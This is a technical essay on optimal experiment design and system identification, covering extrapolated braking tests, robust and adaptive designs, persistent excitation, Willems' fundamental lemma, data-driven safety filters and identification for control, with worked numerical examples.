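How does anyone know that half at 10 and half at 20 is the best split, and not just better than the few alternatives someone thought to try? Kiefer and Wolfowitz (1960) answered this in *The Equivalence of Two Extremum Problems*. Multiply the variance of the prediction at speed v by the number of runs, divide by the noise variance, and call the result s(v). Averaged over the runs in the plan, s(v) always equals the number of coefficients, which is 2 here. Its largest value over the permitted speeds therefore can't be below 2. The equivalence theorem states that three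 conditions always hold together:

- the plan is D-optimal;
- the plan is G-optimal over the permitted test conditions;
- the largest value of s(v) equals the number of coefficients.

The theorem allows any division of the runs, including fractions, so a real plan may need some rounding.

The third condition gives the engineer a quick check. For the plan with half the stops from 10 m/s and half from 20 m/s, s(v) is exactly 2 at those two speeds and lower at every other speed up to 20 m/s, so no other plan does better on either criterion. *The Statistical Compass* (2026) calls the theorem a "design compass" because the check doesn't require comparing the plan with every alternative. When a plan fails, the peak of s(v) shows where to add a stop. For ordinary driving, s(v) peaks at 20 m/s, where it reaches 22, so one more stop from that speed would increase the determinant more than a stop from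 any other. Some algorithms build a good design by repeatedly adding stops at the peak.

The theorem also connects these criteria with coverage. If a model has a separate parameter for each state-action pair and the noise is equal across pairs, s for a pair is one divided by that pair's share of the data. The G-optimal plan then samples all pairs equally, and the largest s equals the number of pairs. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) uses the theorem this way to choose what to sample when a model learns from comparisons between responses.

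The equivalence requires predictions to cover the same range as the tests. If the tests stop at 20 m/s but the claims extend to 30 m/s, the prediction at 30 m/s has the largest variance, and the plan that minimises that variance is the c-optimal plan, not the D-optimal one.

For c-optimal plans, Elfving's theorem provides the corresponding check. *Optimal designs for estimating individual coefficients in polynomial regression with no intercept* (Dette, Melas and Shpilev, 2019) applies it to formulas of the same form as the braking one. The engineer looks for a curve av + bv² that stays between −1 and 1 at every permitted speed and reaches one of those limits at each test speed. For the braking test, the curve rises to 1 at 8.3 m/s and falls to −1 at 20 m/s. At 30 m/s it reaches −5.87, and dividing 5.87 by the square root of the number of runs, 100, gives the standard error of 0.587 m. The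 same curve works for any target speed above 20 m/s, so only the split between the two test speeds changes. For a claim about 25 m/s, the engineer would make 42% of the stops from 8.3 m/s, instead of the 53% used for 30 m/s.

### What the standard error takes for granted

The plans limited to 20 m/s include no stops from 30 m/s, so by the coverage ratio, a controller that drives at 30 m/s has infinitely bad coverage. The calculation still gives a standard error of 0.60 m, but only because it assumes that the same quadratic formula holds at both speeds. Broniatowski and Celant, whose extrapolation designs assume a polynomial of known degree, call knowing the degree "an important and strong assumption".

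Suppose the brakes lose some grip as they heat up, which adds 0.0002v³ to the true distance. That is 0.2 m at 10 m/s, 1.6 m at 20 m/s and 5.4 m at 30 m/s. A quadratic fitted to the D-optimal data accounts for most of the extra distance, but its prediction at 30 m/s is still 1.2 m too short on average, which is twice the standard error. Under the c-optimal plan, the average shortfall is 1.3 m. More stops would reduce the standard error but not this bias.

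The engineer could not tell from the fit that the curve was wrong, because a curve with two free coefficients passes exactly through two averages whatever the true shape is. Bischoff and Miller (2006), in *Optimal designs which are efficient for lack of fit tests*, describe this as a general defect of the classical optimal designs for polynomials. Such designs use only as many distinct test conditions as the assumed polynomial has coefficients, so they cannot detect departures from it.

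A third test speed would help with the cubic term, which affects the braking distance at every speed, but not with brakes that start to fade only above 22 m/s. Every stop from 20 m/s or below would come out the same with or without the fade, so no test plan on this track can show that the formula still holds at 30 m/s. The 79.0 m bound therefore depends on the assumption that this car's braking distance follows the quadratic formula all the way up to 30 m/s.

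### Reserving runs to test the formula

Bischoff and Miller propose spreading a fixed share of the runs over the whole test range so that a statistical test can detect departures from the formula. They then choose the remaining runs to make the full plan as precise as possible. If the test rejects the formula, they regard the data as useless for estimating its coefficients.

For this protection, the engineer can spread 20 of the 100 stops evenly between 0 and 20 m/s and split the other 80 between two speeds, 10 and 20 m/s. The standard error at 30 m/s then rises only from 0.60 m to 0.63 m. Software can also balance several aims at once. In an example from *MOODE* (2024), a package for designing experiments, a plan that prioritized precise estimates used 14 distinct combinations of settings, one that prioritized robustness to missing terms used 27, and a compromise used 19.

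A plan that can detect the problem may still need a great many stops to do so. A cubic term of 0.0002v³ bends the curve only slightly below 20 m/s. Even the best plan for finding it, with stops from about 3.9, 14.6 and 20 m/s, would need roughly 2,100 stops for an 80% chance of detection at the 5% significance level. With 100 stops, the formula would usually pass the test, and its prediction would still be more than a metre short. Passing is therefore decent evidence for the formula within the tested range but weak evidence for extrapolating beyond it, because extrapolation magnifies departures too small for the test to detect.

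### Robust designs

Another reply is to assume from the start that the formula is somewhat wrong, as Box and Draper (1959) did in *A Basis for the Selection of a Response Surface Design*. They divided the error of a fitted curve into variance error, from noise, and bias error, from the wrong shape. Their simplest example fits a straight line between −1 and 1 when the truth is a quadratic. If noise were the only concern, the experimenter should place the test points as far from the centre as possible. The best typical (root-mean-square) distance from the centre falls to 0.58 if only bias matters, the same as for an even spread over the range, and is 0.62 when the two errors are equally large. Box and Draper concluded that an experimenter who had to simplify might do better to ignore the noise than the bias.

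An experimenter can limit the worst bias and minimise the variance, or limit the variance and minimise the worst bias. In *Minimum Variance Designs With Constrained Maximum Bias*, Wiens (2025) proves that the same family of designs solves both problems. In a straight-line example with 40 possible test points, the plan with the lowest variance puts half of the runs at each end. Spreading the runs evenly raises the variance by almost half but reduces the worst squared bias by a factor of 20, which is attractive when the claims concern the range that was tested.

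A good choice of test points helps less with predictions beyond the tested range. In *Robust designs for one-point extrapolation*, Wiens and Xu (2008) studied predictions at a single untested point. Their main application was accelerated life testing, in which engineers test products under unusual stress and extrapolate to the lower stress of normal use. They found that the performance of a variance-minimising design typically deteriorates quickly as the true curve departs from the assumed one. Their worst-case bias has two parts. The first comes from departures inside the tested range, and a good choice of test points can reduce it. The second is the largest departure the experimenter is willing to allow at the untested point itself, and no design can reduce it.

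Whether the braking claim holds depends on this second part. If the engineer allows for the true distance at 30 m/s being up to 2 m longer than the formula gives, the upper bound rises from 79.0 m to at least 81.0 m and the claim fails. It holds only if the allowance is about 1 m or less. The engineer has to base the allowance on evidence other than the stops, such as bench tests of the brakes at high temperature or measurements on similar cars.

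The engineer could also find a longer track and test at 30 m/s directly. Three stops from that speed would give a standard error of 0.58 m, about the same as the best plan for 100 stops below 20 m/s, and the result wouldn't depend on the quadratic formula. It would depend on the scatter at 30 m/s also being about 1 m. Three stops are too few to check that, so ten or twenty would be better. The case for extrapolation is strongest where a direct test is dangerous or impossible, but a wrong formula also does the most harm there.

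### When the best test depends on the answer

The braking formula is linear in its coefficients, so the engineer could calculate M in advance. In a nonlinear model, M changes with the unknown parameters, so the best experiment depends on the parameters it is supposed to measure. The same problem arose in choosing the best split between descents and slips for the warehouse robot.

Suppose the engineer heats the brakes by T degrees and measures what fraction of their cold friction remains, with equally noisy measurements at every temperature. The model for this fraction is e^(−θT). Measurements at low or very high temperatures give little information about θ, because the brakes have lost almost none of their friction or almost all of it. The information from one measurement is proportional to T²e^(−2θT), which is greatest at T = 1/θ. If θ is 0.002, the best test heats the brakes by 500 degrees,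 and if θ is 0.006, by about 167 degrees.

Huan and colleagues describe several approaches, the crudest of which is to design for a best guess of the parameter, which they call local design. Minimax design uses the parameter value that would be hardest to estimate. Bayesian design averages the criterion over a prior distribution. The table compares these approaches for an engineer who knows only that θ is either 0.002 or 0.006. The Bayesian row assigns the two values equal probability and averages the logarithm of the variance. Each percentage is the information a plan yields relative to the best possible test for that value of θ.

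| Approach | Test temperature | If θ = 0.002 | If θ = 0.006 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local design, guessing 0.002 | 500 degrees | 100% | 16% |
| Minimax | 167 degrees | 42% | 100% |
| Bayesian average | 250 degrees | 68% | 83% |

A wrong guess would force the engineer to take about six times as many measurements. The minimax plan avoids the worst outcome but is far from optimal if the brakes fade slowly. The Bayesian plan is a sensible compromise here, although its result depends on the odds the engineer assigned.

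A sequential design avoids settling the question in advance. The engineer could take a first batch of measurements at 250 degrees, estimate θ, take the next batch at the new best temperature, and repeat. This quickly recovers most of what the poor starting point lost. It does require time to react between batches, and Wiens and Xu note that many accelerated life tests don't allow for that. (In a dynamical system, each input also changes the state in which the next one acts, so the engineer has to design a whole sequence of inputs.)

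Adaptive methods deal with unknown parameters but not with a wrong formula, and they can make its effects worse. A Bayesian design uses the same model to choose the experiments and interpret the results. *Characterizing the robustness of Bayesian adaptive experimental designs to active learning bias* (2022) tested the effect of a wrong model on simulated data from a quadratic curve. When the fitted model was also a quadratic, adaptive designs reduced the prediction error faster than random sampling. When it was a straight line, their predictions ended up worse than those from random sampling.

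Tang, Sloman and Kaski (2025) analyse the reason in *Representative, Informative, and De-Amplifying*. Their bound on the prediction error multiplies the squared error of the best available model by the coverage ratio, taken over test conditions instead of state-action pairs. Tests chosen only for being informative will concentrate on a few conditions, which can make the ratio very large. Tang and colleagues therefore also reward tests that resemble the conditions of use, and tests whose fitting errors tend to offset the model's own errors. In their experiments, this did better than seeking information alone. But their theory assumes that every condition has some chance of appearing in the data. If the car will drive at 30 m/s but the track only allows tests up to 20 m/s, the ratio is infinite and the bound gives no assurance.

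## Adaptive controllers whose own data taught them too little

In the braking test, the engineer chose the speed of every stop in advance. When a system runs continuously, its controller chooses each input in response to the latest measurement, so the controller is also the exploration policy. An adaptive controller uses each measurement to update its estimates of the system's coefficients, then recomputes its own settings from those estimates. This is useful when the system changes over time, for example when a robot's load varies. But good control keeps the system close to its target, and data from a system that barely moves contain little information about how it would respond under other conditions.

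### Two systems that look the same under feedback

Let y(t) be the gap between a robot's speed and its target at step t, and let u(t) be the correction that the controller sends to the motor. Suppose that

y(t+1) = a·y(t) + b·u(t)

where a is the share of the gap that would remain without a correction, and b is the strength of the motor's response. The controller uses feedback, u(t) = −k·y(t), with a gain of k. Each step then multiplies the gap by a − bk, and the gap dies out if this multiplier lies between −1 and 1.

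With a gain of 1, the data determine only a − b. If the gap shrinks to 40% of its size at every step, then a − b = 0.4, and many pairs of coefficients fit equally well. Two of them are enough to show the danger:

| Gain | Multiplier if a = 0.9, b = 0.5 | Multiplier if a = 1.4, b = 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 0.5 | 0.65 | 0.9 |
| 3 | −0.6 | −1.6 |

If the engineer raises the gain to 3, the first robot stays stable, but the second overshoots by more at every step. The engineer could never tell which robot it is from more data at a gain of 1, even if random disturbances kept the speed changing. The input is always exactly −y(t), so raising a and b by the same amount leaves every prediction unchanged. The information matrix is therefore singular, as it was when all hundred stops were from 30 m/s. Control engineers call this a loss of identifiability under feedback.

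An adaptive controller can get stuck with a wrong model that predicts its data perfectly. Suppose it aims for a multiplier of 0.4 and has estimated a = 1.4 and b = 1.0, when the true values are 0.9 and 0.5. It calculates a gain of 1 and observes a multiplier of exactly 0.4, as predicted, so there is no prediction error from which to correct the estimates.

### Adding a probing signal

The engineer can settle the question by adding a small random signal r(t) to the input, so that u(t) = −y(t) + r(t). The next gap is then (a − b)·y(t) + b·r(t). Because r(t) is unrelated to y(t), the data now determine b separately.

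Suppose the true pair is 0.9 and 0.5, and a random disturbance with a standard deviation of 1 acts on the robot at every step. Using a probing signal with a standard deviation of 0.5, the engineer can estimate b with a standard error of 0.1 after 400 steps. If the estimates equal the true values, the 95% limit on the multiplier at a gain of 3 is −0.94, just inside the stable range, so the engineer can support the claim. The probing increases the scatter of the robot's speed by only about 3%. If the signal's standard deviation were 0.1, the same precision would take about 10,000 steps.

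Running the robot for a while at a gain of 0.5 also works, because the two pairs then give different multipliers, 0.65 and 0.9. But with equal time at each gain, the engineer would need about 1,400 steps to match the 400 with probing. This is because the multiplier at a gain of 3 equals five times the multiplier at 1 minus four times the multiplier at 0.5, and calculating it this way magnifies the noise, just as extrapolating from 10 and 15 m/s did.

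Lowering the gain is also riskier than adding the probing signal. A gain of 0.5 is stable only if b is below 1.2, and the data collected at a gain of 1 cannot establish that. With the probing signal, the gain stays at 1, where the robot is stable whichever pair is correct.

### Persistent excitation

The standard condition for how much an input must vary is called persistent excitation of order K. It uses a table called a Hankel matrix, which has K rows. The first row is the input sequence, and each later row is the same sequence starting one step later than the row above. The input is persistently exciting of order K if no row is a weighted sum of the others.

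A constant input has order 1, since all the rows are identical. A sinusoid has order 2, because each of its values is a fixed combination of the previous two:

u(t+1) = 2cos(ω)·u(t) − u(t−1)

where ω is the frequency per step. Each further sinusoid with a different frequency adds 2 to the order, and a constant offset adds 1. (The exception is a signal that flips sign at every step, the fastest that a sampled system allows, which adds only 1.) The order also depends on the length of the experiment. According to *A note on input signal generators* (2026), a single input recorded for T steps cannot have an order above (T + 1)/2.

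If the engineer can measure all n states of a linear system and there is no noise, an input of order n + 1 is enough to determine the system's coefficients. The robot has one state, so it needs order 2, which a single sinusoid provides. Feedback alone doesn't reach order 2 because, without disturbances, each input is 0.4 times the one before, which makes the second row of the table a multiple of the first.

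With disturbances, this test can be misleading, because the feedback input looks random and passes at a high order even though the data still determine only a − b. *Learning Safety Filters for Unknown Discrete-Time Linear Systems* (Farokhi, Leong and colleagues, 2021) uses a stricter version that applies to states and inputs together. In every window of a fixed length, the combined data must vary by at least a minimum amount in every direction. When u(t) = −y(t), the data don't vary at all in the direction that corresponds to raising a and b by the same amount, so they fail this version however long the robot runs.

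### Drift and bursting

If the data fit every pair of coefficients on a line, noise can move an adaptive controller's estimates along that line. This is especially likely if the controller discounts old data to follow changes in the system. The drift has no visible effect at first, because for the controller that aims for a multiplier of 0.4, every pair on the line a − b = 0.4 leads to a gain of 1.

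Trouble starts when the estimate of b gets close to zero. The controller calculates its gain as (a − 0.4)/b, so estimates of 0.405 for a and 0.005 for b still give a gain of 1, but a small error that raises the estimate of a to 0.415 triples the gain. If the true values are a = 1.4 and b = 1.0, the gap then grows by 60% at every step and changes sign each time. These swings produce informative data, from which the controller quickly recovers good estimates. Once the robot settles, the data become uninformative and the estimates begin to drift again. Engineers call these episodes bursting.

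In 1997, *Bursting Scenaria in Adaptive Algorithms* gave a method for constructing bursting episodes for a wide class of adaptive algorithms that lack sufficient excitation. It also showed that without constraints on the input, arbitrarily small disturbances or model errors limit the worst-case performance these algorithms can guarantee. Bursting begins with a quiet period, so even a long quiet period is weak evidence that an adaptive controller is safe.

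### The Rohrs counterexample

By the end of the 1970s, control theorists had proved that several adaptive controllers were stable. Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues (1983) examined the assumptions behind those proofs in *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics*. The proofs required the designer to know certain structural facts about the system, such as an upper limit on its complexity, but no designer knows these facts exactly for real hardware. The proofs also did not account for persistent disturbances.

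Rohrs and colleagues simulated a simple system whose main response had a time constant of one second. They designed the controller as if this response were the whole system, but the simulation also included dynamics about 15 times faster. The controller adjusted two gains, one on the commanded value and one on the measured output, to make the system respond like a chosen reference model. It changed each gain at a rate equal to the tracking error times the signal that gain multiplied.

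In one simulation, the command was a constant 0.3 plus a sinusoid with an amplitude of 1.85 and a frequency of 16.1 radians per second. At this frequency, the neglected dynamics delayed the response by half a cycle, so the feedback reinforced the error instead of reducing it. The gains grew steadily until the system became violently unstable. No instability appeared with a similar command at 8 radians per second, where the delay was 133 degrees, less than half a cycle.

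Disturbances caused a slower failure. Rohrs and colleagues held the command at a constant 2 and added a sinusoidal disturbance with an amplitude of 0.5, again at 8 radians per second. The output appeared to settle into a steady oscillation, and someone watching only the output at that stage would have concluded that the controller worked. Meanwhile, the gain on the measured output kept drifting, and eventually the system became unstable. The gain drifted because the error and the measurement both contained the same sinusoid. The product of two such sinusoids generally has a nonzero average, which the controller kept adding to the gain. A smaller disturbance only delayed the failure. The time to instability was inversely proportional to the square of the disturbance left in the output, so halving that disturbance would quadruple the time.

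Rohrs and colleagues concluded that engineers could not rely on the existing adaptive algorithms in practice. Insufficient excitation does explain the slow failure. A constant command provides excitation of order 1, which is too low to determine two gains, so a curve of gain pairs tracks the command equally well and a disturbance can push the gains along that curve. Adding a sufficiently large, slow sinusoid to the command would determine both gains and largely prevent the drift.

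The fast failure shows that excitation isn't enough. A constant plus a sinusoid provides excitation of order 3, more than two gains require, but the model was wrong at this sinusoid's frequency. Useful excitation has to outweigh the disturbances and stay within the frequencies where the model is a good approximation. Engineers therefore began to monitor excitation while an adaptive controller runs. If the excitation is too weak, they can add a probing signal or stop the updates until the data improve.

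### What one recording can establish

In 2005, Jan Willems and colleagues proved precisely what a well-excited experiment achieves for a linear system without noise. Their result, known as Willems' fundamental lemma, applies to controllable systems, meaning those whose inputs can steer the state anywhere. In the version given by Shakouri, van Waarde and Camlibel (2025) in *A New Perspective on Willems' Fundamental Lemma*, the inputs and outputs of a system with n states are recorded once, using an input that is persistently exciting of order n + L. Every trajectory of length L that the system could produce is then a weighted sum of L-step segments of that recording, and every such sum is a trajectory the system could produce.

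For a system with m inputs and n states, predicting L steps ahead requires a recording of at least (m + 1)(n + L) − 1 steps. If the system has four states and one input, an engineer who wants to predict ten steps ahead needs an input that is persistently exciting of order 14. An input made of seven sinusoids, recorded for 27 steps, can be enough. The engineer can then calculate the effect of any ten-step input sequence without estimating the system's coefficients.

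This is a much stronger conclusion than the finite-state models allowed, since in those models an action that never occurred in the data could lead to any state. A single recording covers policies that nobody has run only because of the assumption that the system is linear and doesn't change. A motor that saturates at high power breaks this assumption, and a recording made at low power wouldn't show the saturation.

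Shakouri and colleagues also proved the converse. If an input falls short of order n + L, some controllable system has a starting state for which the recording doesn't contain all the L-step behaviour. An engineer who knows only that the system is controllable therefore cannot relax the condition. *A note on input signal generators* adds that, for a system with one input, an order below L is never enough. An order from L to n + L − 1 might work by luck, but it generally fails for some starting states.

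Knowing more about the system can lower the requirement. *On Controllability and Persistency of Excitation in Data-Driven Control* (2021) shows that the condition can use the degree of the system's minimal polynomial instead of the number of states n. This degree measures how many distinct kinds of internal motion the system has. A network of a thousand identical, unconnected three-state machines has 3,000 states, but its minimal polynomial has degree at most three.

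### Choosing each input from the data so far

The lemma applies to inputs that the engineer fixes in advance. *Beyond Persistent Excitation* (van Waarde, 2021) showed that fewer samples are needed if the engineer chooses each input after seeing the previous measurements. For a system with m inputs and n states, all of them measured, an input sequence fixed in advance needs at least nm + n + m samples to guarantee that the data determine the coefficients. Van Waarde's method always needs exactly n + m, the fewest any method can use. For a linear system the size of Ross and Bagnell's helicopter, with 21 states and four inputs, that is 25 samples instead of 109.

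The method makes each new sample linearly independent of the earlier ones. In the robot example, suppose the gap is 1 and the controller applies −1, after which the gap is 0.4. The next input can be anything except −0.4, which would make the second state-input pair a multiple of the first. The feedback controller would choose exactly that input. If the engineer applies no correction instead, the next gap is 0.36 for the first pair of coefficients and 0.56 for the second, so two steps are enough to tell which pair is correct. Van Waarde notes that independent random inputs drawn from a normal distribution also succeed in n + m steps with probability 1.

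### When the measurements are noisy

With noise, the input must differ from −0.4 by a large enough margin. An input of −0.3 would satisfy the condition, but the two pairs would then predict next gaps of 0.21 and 0.26, and a small disturbance could hide that difference. *A quantitative and constructive proof of Willems' Fundamental Lemma and its implications* (2022) replaces the yes-or-no condition with a quantitative one that can guarantee a stated level of excitation despite noise.

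Shakouri, van Waarde and Camlibel (2026), in *Experiment Design for Set-membership Identification*, connect the level of excitation to the size of an uncertainty set. They assume that the disturbance never exceeds a known limit ε and keep every set of coefficients that could have produced the data. If the engineer uses the centre of this set as the estimate, its worst-case error after T steps is at most

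√T × ε / s

where s is the smallest singular value of the table of states and inputs. It measures how much the data vary in the direction in which they vary least. If s is zero, as it is under pure feedback, the uncertainty set is unbounded.

Suppose ε is 0.03 and the robot's first two gaps are again 1 and 0.4. After an initial input of −1, a second input of −0.3 gives s = 0.07 and an error bound of 0.64, and both original pairs could still fit the data. A second input of 1 instead gives s = 0.92 and an error bound of 0.05, which rules out at least one of the pairs. Both experiments take two steps, but the better one involves deliberately pushing the robot away from its target.

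The same paper studies how prior knowledge reduces the excitation required. It aims to find a "universal" input that gives sufficiently accurate results for every system consistent with what the engineer already knows. In one example, a spacecraft approaches another in orbit. Physics supplies the equations of motion, leaving only the orbital rate and the spacecraft's mass unknown. An input that relies only on controllability would need at least 14 steps. With the equations known and no noise, a six-step experiment is enough, with one brief thrust at the start, another at the end, and the engines off in between. As with the braking formula, the saving depends on the equations being right.

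Another example is a network of a thousand identical machines with bounded noise. Shakouri and colleagues achieve the desired accuracy with 11 samples, whereas the earlier robust version of Willems' lemma requires at least 6,005,000. The reduction comes from knowing that all the machines are the same. Each has three states and two inputs, and the classical formula requires 3 × 2 + 3 + 2 = 11 samples for one machine alone. The inputs must be very large, on the order of a million times the noise limit, which might be impossible or dangerous on real hardware. Shakouri and colleagues do not address experiments that must keep the system within safe limits, and leave them to future work.

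### Excitation in a safety filter

A safety filter sits between a controller and the system and changes an input when the next state might otherwise be unsafe. The filter that Farokhi and colleagues designed works on linear systems with unknown coefficients. At each step, it fits the coefficients by least squares to all the data so far. It then chooses the permitted input closest to the controller's proposal for which the predicted next state is inside the safe region by a sufficient margin. For a limit on a single state, that margin is

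d × n × β / √q + √(2rn / δ)

The first term covers errors in the model and depends on d and q. Here d is the largest combined size of the state and the input, and q is the smallest eigenvalue of a matrix, similar to an information matrix, that adds up the variation in past states and inputs. The factor β sets the confidence level and grows very slowly with the amount of data. The second term covers the disturbance, whose variance is at most r. If some input satisfies the margin, the next state is safe with probability at least 1 − δ.

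Under persistent excitation, q grows in proportion to the number of steps, and Farokhi and colleagues prove that the model-error term shrinks to zero. Under pure feedback, q never grows. The table applies their formula to the robot with a = 0.9, b = 0.5 and δ = 5%, with the gap and the input both limited to ±20. It also assumes the engineer knows that a² + b² is at most 4. As before, the disturbance has a standard deviation of 1, and the margins are measured in that unit.

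| Steps of data | Model-error margin, feedback only | Model-error margin, with probing of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 400 | 231 | 36 |
| 10,000 | 247 | 8.1 |
| 100,000 | 258 | 2.7 |

Without probing, the margin is more than ten times the limit on the gap. It rises slightly as data accumulate, because β grows while q stays the same, so the filter can never approve an input. With probing, 10,000 steps bring the total margin down to 14.4, including 6.3 for the disturbance, and the filter becomes usable. The formula is conservative, since 400 steps were enough to support the separate claim about a gain of 3. It allows for the worst-determined combination of coefficients at every input, even at u(t) = −y(t), whose effect the feedback data determine well.

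The disturbance term is also loose, and excitation does not reduce it. The guarantee covers only one step. To keep the total risk over 20 steps below 5%, an engineer could set δ to 0.25% per step, but the disturbance term would then rise to 28, above the limit of 20. A normally distributed disturbance would stay within about 3.2 with the same confidence. Farokhi and colleagues also estimate the size of the disturbance from the data, which lets them reduce this term.

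The larger difficulty is that the filter assumes excitation but does not produce it. It changes the controller's proposals as little as possible, so if the controller never probes, the filter won't either. It may even cancel a probing signal near the edge of the safe region. The filter also needs a usable margin from the first step, when the model is least accurate. Farokhi and colleagues suggest starting with small limits on the state and the input, which reduces d, and widening them as the model improves. With limits of ±2 in the robot example, the model-error margin after 10,000 steps of probing would be 0.8 instead of 8.1, but the disturbance term of 6.3 would still exceed the whole safe range. The engineer would need a better estimate of the disturbance before starting with limits that small.

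## Identifying a plant in order to control it safely

Industrial plants add another constraint to data collection because they have to keep producing while engineers test them. Suppose a controller in a chemical plant adjusts a heater to hold a tank of liquid at a set temperature, and an engineer wants to replace it with one that corrects deviations faster. Shutting the tank down for experiments would be expensive, and a strong test signal could spoil a batch, so the engineer wants the gentlest test that still shows the new controller is safe. Identification for control addresses this problem by looking for a model whose errors are small where they matter to the controller built from it.

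### A poor model that yields a good controller

Suppose turning up a tank's heater by one unit eventually warms the tank by one degree, with a time constant of one hour. Engineers write this response as the transfer function 1/(s + 1), where s stands for frequency. *Identification for Control* (Gevers, 2005) compares this system with the model 1/s. If the model were right, the tank would keep warming by one degree an hour forever, which no real tank would do.

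Whether a model is good enough depends on the controller as well as the plant. Suppose a controller sets the heater to −K times the temperature deviation. A deviation then dies out at a rate of K + 1 per hour in the real tank and K per hour in the model. With K = 50, the rates are 51 and 50, so the model is off by about 2%. With K = 0.1, they are 1.1 and 0.1, so the model is off by a factor of 11.

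As in the braking test, collecting more data reduces a fitted model's variance error, which comes from noise, but not its bias error, which comes from a formula that cannot match the real system. The engineer can still influence which frequencies the bias affects most, because least squares fits a model best at the frequencies that dominate the data.

For example, suppose the engineer fits the model g/s to noise-free data from the tank. If the heater cycles once every 38 minutes during the test, the best fit is g = 0.99. If it cycles once every 63 hours, the best fit is g = 0.0099. The engineer wants deviations to die out at a rate of 50 per hour. The first model gives a gain of 50.5 and a real rate of 51.5 per hour. The second gives a gain of about 5,050, which would make the loop a hundred times faster than planned. No real heater responds that quickly, and the neglected delays would probably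 make the loop unstable, much as they did in the simulations by Rohrs and colleagues.

### From an experiment to a stability guarantee

Robust control turns an uncertainty set into a stability guarantee. The engineer looks for a controller that stabilises every model in the set, and among those chooses the one with the best worst case:

minimise over C the largest value of J(G, C) for any G in D

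where D is the uncertainty set and J(G, C) is the cost of running controller C on model G. If D contains the real plant with 95% probability, the chosen controller stabilises the real plant with at least that probability. Until about 1990, the theory simply assumed that someone had supplied D. Researchers then began to estimate it from data, often as the confidence ellipsoid around a least-squares fit, whose shape depends on the experiment.

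Gevers reports a simulation that shows how much this matters. The plant is

y(t) = 1.4y(t−1) − 0.45y(t−2) + u(t−1) + 0.25u(t−2) + e(t)

where e is random noise with a variance of 1. Simple feedback keeps this plant stable up to a gain of 2.2. The aim was to find the highest gain that stabilises every model in the 95% ellipsoid. One experiment applied random inputs without feedback. The other kept a controller with a gain of 1 running and added a random signal to its target, scaled so that the output varied as much as in the first experiment. Each ran 100 times, with 1,000 samples per run.

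| Experiment | Average certified gain | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Without feedback | 1.36 | 0.35 |
| With feedback | 2.04 | 0.14 |

The true limit is 2.2, so data gathered under feedback let the engineer certify nearly all of the safe range. But the two experiments were matched only on output variance. The plant's equation gives an input variance of about 66 with feedback and 1 without. Without feedback, noise accounts for 18.5 of the total output variance of 47. Feedback reduces that contribution to 2.1, so the engineer can probe much harder at the same total output variance. The comparison is fair for a plant where variation in the product costs money, but not for one where the limit is what the actuator can do.

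### Testing under the controller that will be used

Feedback also makes the test resemble the conditions of use. Let G₀ be the real plant, Ĝ the model and C the new controller. The difference between how the plant and the model respond to a change of target under C is

(G₀ − Ĝ) × C / ((1 + G₀C)(1 + ĜC))

so the model has to be accurate only at frequencies where the factor after (G₀ − Ĝ) is large. If C is already running during the test, the data carry much of this weighting automatically, and a suitable filter can supply the rest.

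In 1986, Gevers and Ljung asked which experiment would minimise the average loss of performance when an engineer designs a controller as if the estimated model were exact. They studied minimum variance control, which makes the output fluctuate as little as possible. They found that the best experiment is run with the optimal minimum variance controller already controlling the plant.

The tank shows why. Suppose its temperature deviation y(t) follows the same equation as the robot's speed, y(t+1) = a·y(t) + b·u(t), with a = 0.9, b = 0.5 and a random disturbance with a standard deviation of 1. The gain that minimises fluctuations is a/b = 1.8, which makes the multiplier a − 1.8b equal to zero. To check that gain, the engineer needs to know a − 1.8b, and data gathered at a gain of 1.8 give the most precise estimate of it. With 400 steps and a probing signal of 0.5, the standard error is 0.05,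 compared with 0.09 for data gathered at a gain of 1.

The engineer would need the optimal controller to run the experiment that finds it. The analysis also relied on variance formulas for models with very many coefficients, and researchers later found that these formulas can be misleading for small models.

### Why repeating the process need not converge

The natural response is to fit a model to data from the current controller, use it to design a new controller, install that controller and repeat. Process industries adopted this procedure quickly because their computers already recorded large amounts of data under feedback control. Gevers cites evidence that most of the improvement comes after the first round. He also warns that the procedure may not reach the best achievable performance, or even settle on a stable loop.

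Both outcomes can occur with one simple model. Suppose the engineer assumes that a = 1, meaning that a deviation would persist in full without a correction, and fits only b. (This is the discrete version of the model 1/s.) With plenty of data from a gain of k, the fitted value of b is (1 − a + bk)/k, where a and b are the true values. The engineer then uses the fitted model to calculate the gain that should produce the target multiplier. The table shows the results for the tank, with a target of 0, and for a plant with a = 1.4 and b = 1.0, with a target of 0.7.

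| Update | Gain for the tank | Gain for the other plant |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| 1 | 1.67 | 0.64 |
| 2 | 1.79 | 0.79 |
| 3 | 1.80 | 0.60 |
| 6 | 1.80 | 1.12 |
| 8 | 1.80 | 2.10 |
| 9 | 1.80 | 0.37 |

For the tank, the gain reaches its best value of 1.80, although the model never becomes correct. For the other plant, the engineer starts close to the right gain of 0.70, but each update overshoots it by more than the last. The ninth gain is below 0.4, the minimum needed to keep this plant stable. Each new gain changes the data and therefore the fitted b, and for this plant the change in b overcorrects the gain.

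This example would converge if each update moved only halfway to the calculated gain. Checking each new controller against an uncertainty set might not help, because a set that contains only models with a = 1 excludes the real plant.

### The least costly experiment

Classical experiment design fixes a budget, such as the power of the input, and asks for the most precise model it can buy. Bombois and colleagues (2006) worked on the reverse problem, known as least costly identification for control:

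minimise the cost of the experiment, subject to the new controller meeting its specification for every model in the resulting uncertainty set

The specification determines how small the set has to be, and in which directions. Collecting data for more precision than that disrupts the plant unnecessarily. The disruption can be measured by the total power of the input in an experiment without feedback, or by the loss of control performance that the probing signal causes in an experiment with feedback. Gevers quotes an estimate that about 75% of the cost of an advanced control project goes into developing the model.

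Take the tank again, running at a gain of 1. The engineer has 400 steps and wants to show that a gain of 3 would be stable for every model in the 95% ellipsoid. The true multiplier at that gain is −0.6, and the limit is −1. The ellipsoid extends 2.45 standard errors from the estimate, so the standard error must be at most 0.163. Three probing signals can achieve this, if the estimates equal the true values:

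| Probing signal | Typical size | Increase in the temperature's variance |
|---|---|---|
| Nearly constant | 0.92 | 50% |
| Independent random values | 0.64 | 10% |
| Sign flips at every step | 0.61 | 4% |

All three support the same safety claim, but the slow signal disturbs the tank about twelve times as much as the fast one. The tank responds strongly to slow changes, and the existing controller has to counteract them. If variance is the only drawback that matters, the best possible signal is the one that flips at every step. Doubling the test's length would halve the increase to 2%, but the total disturbance would stay about the same.

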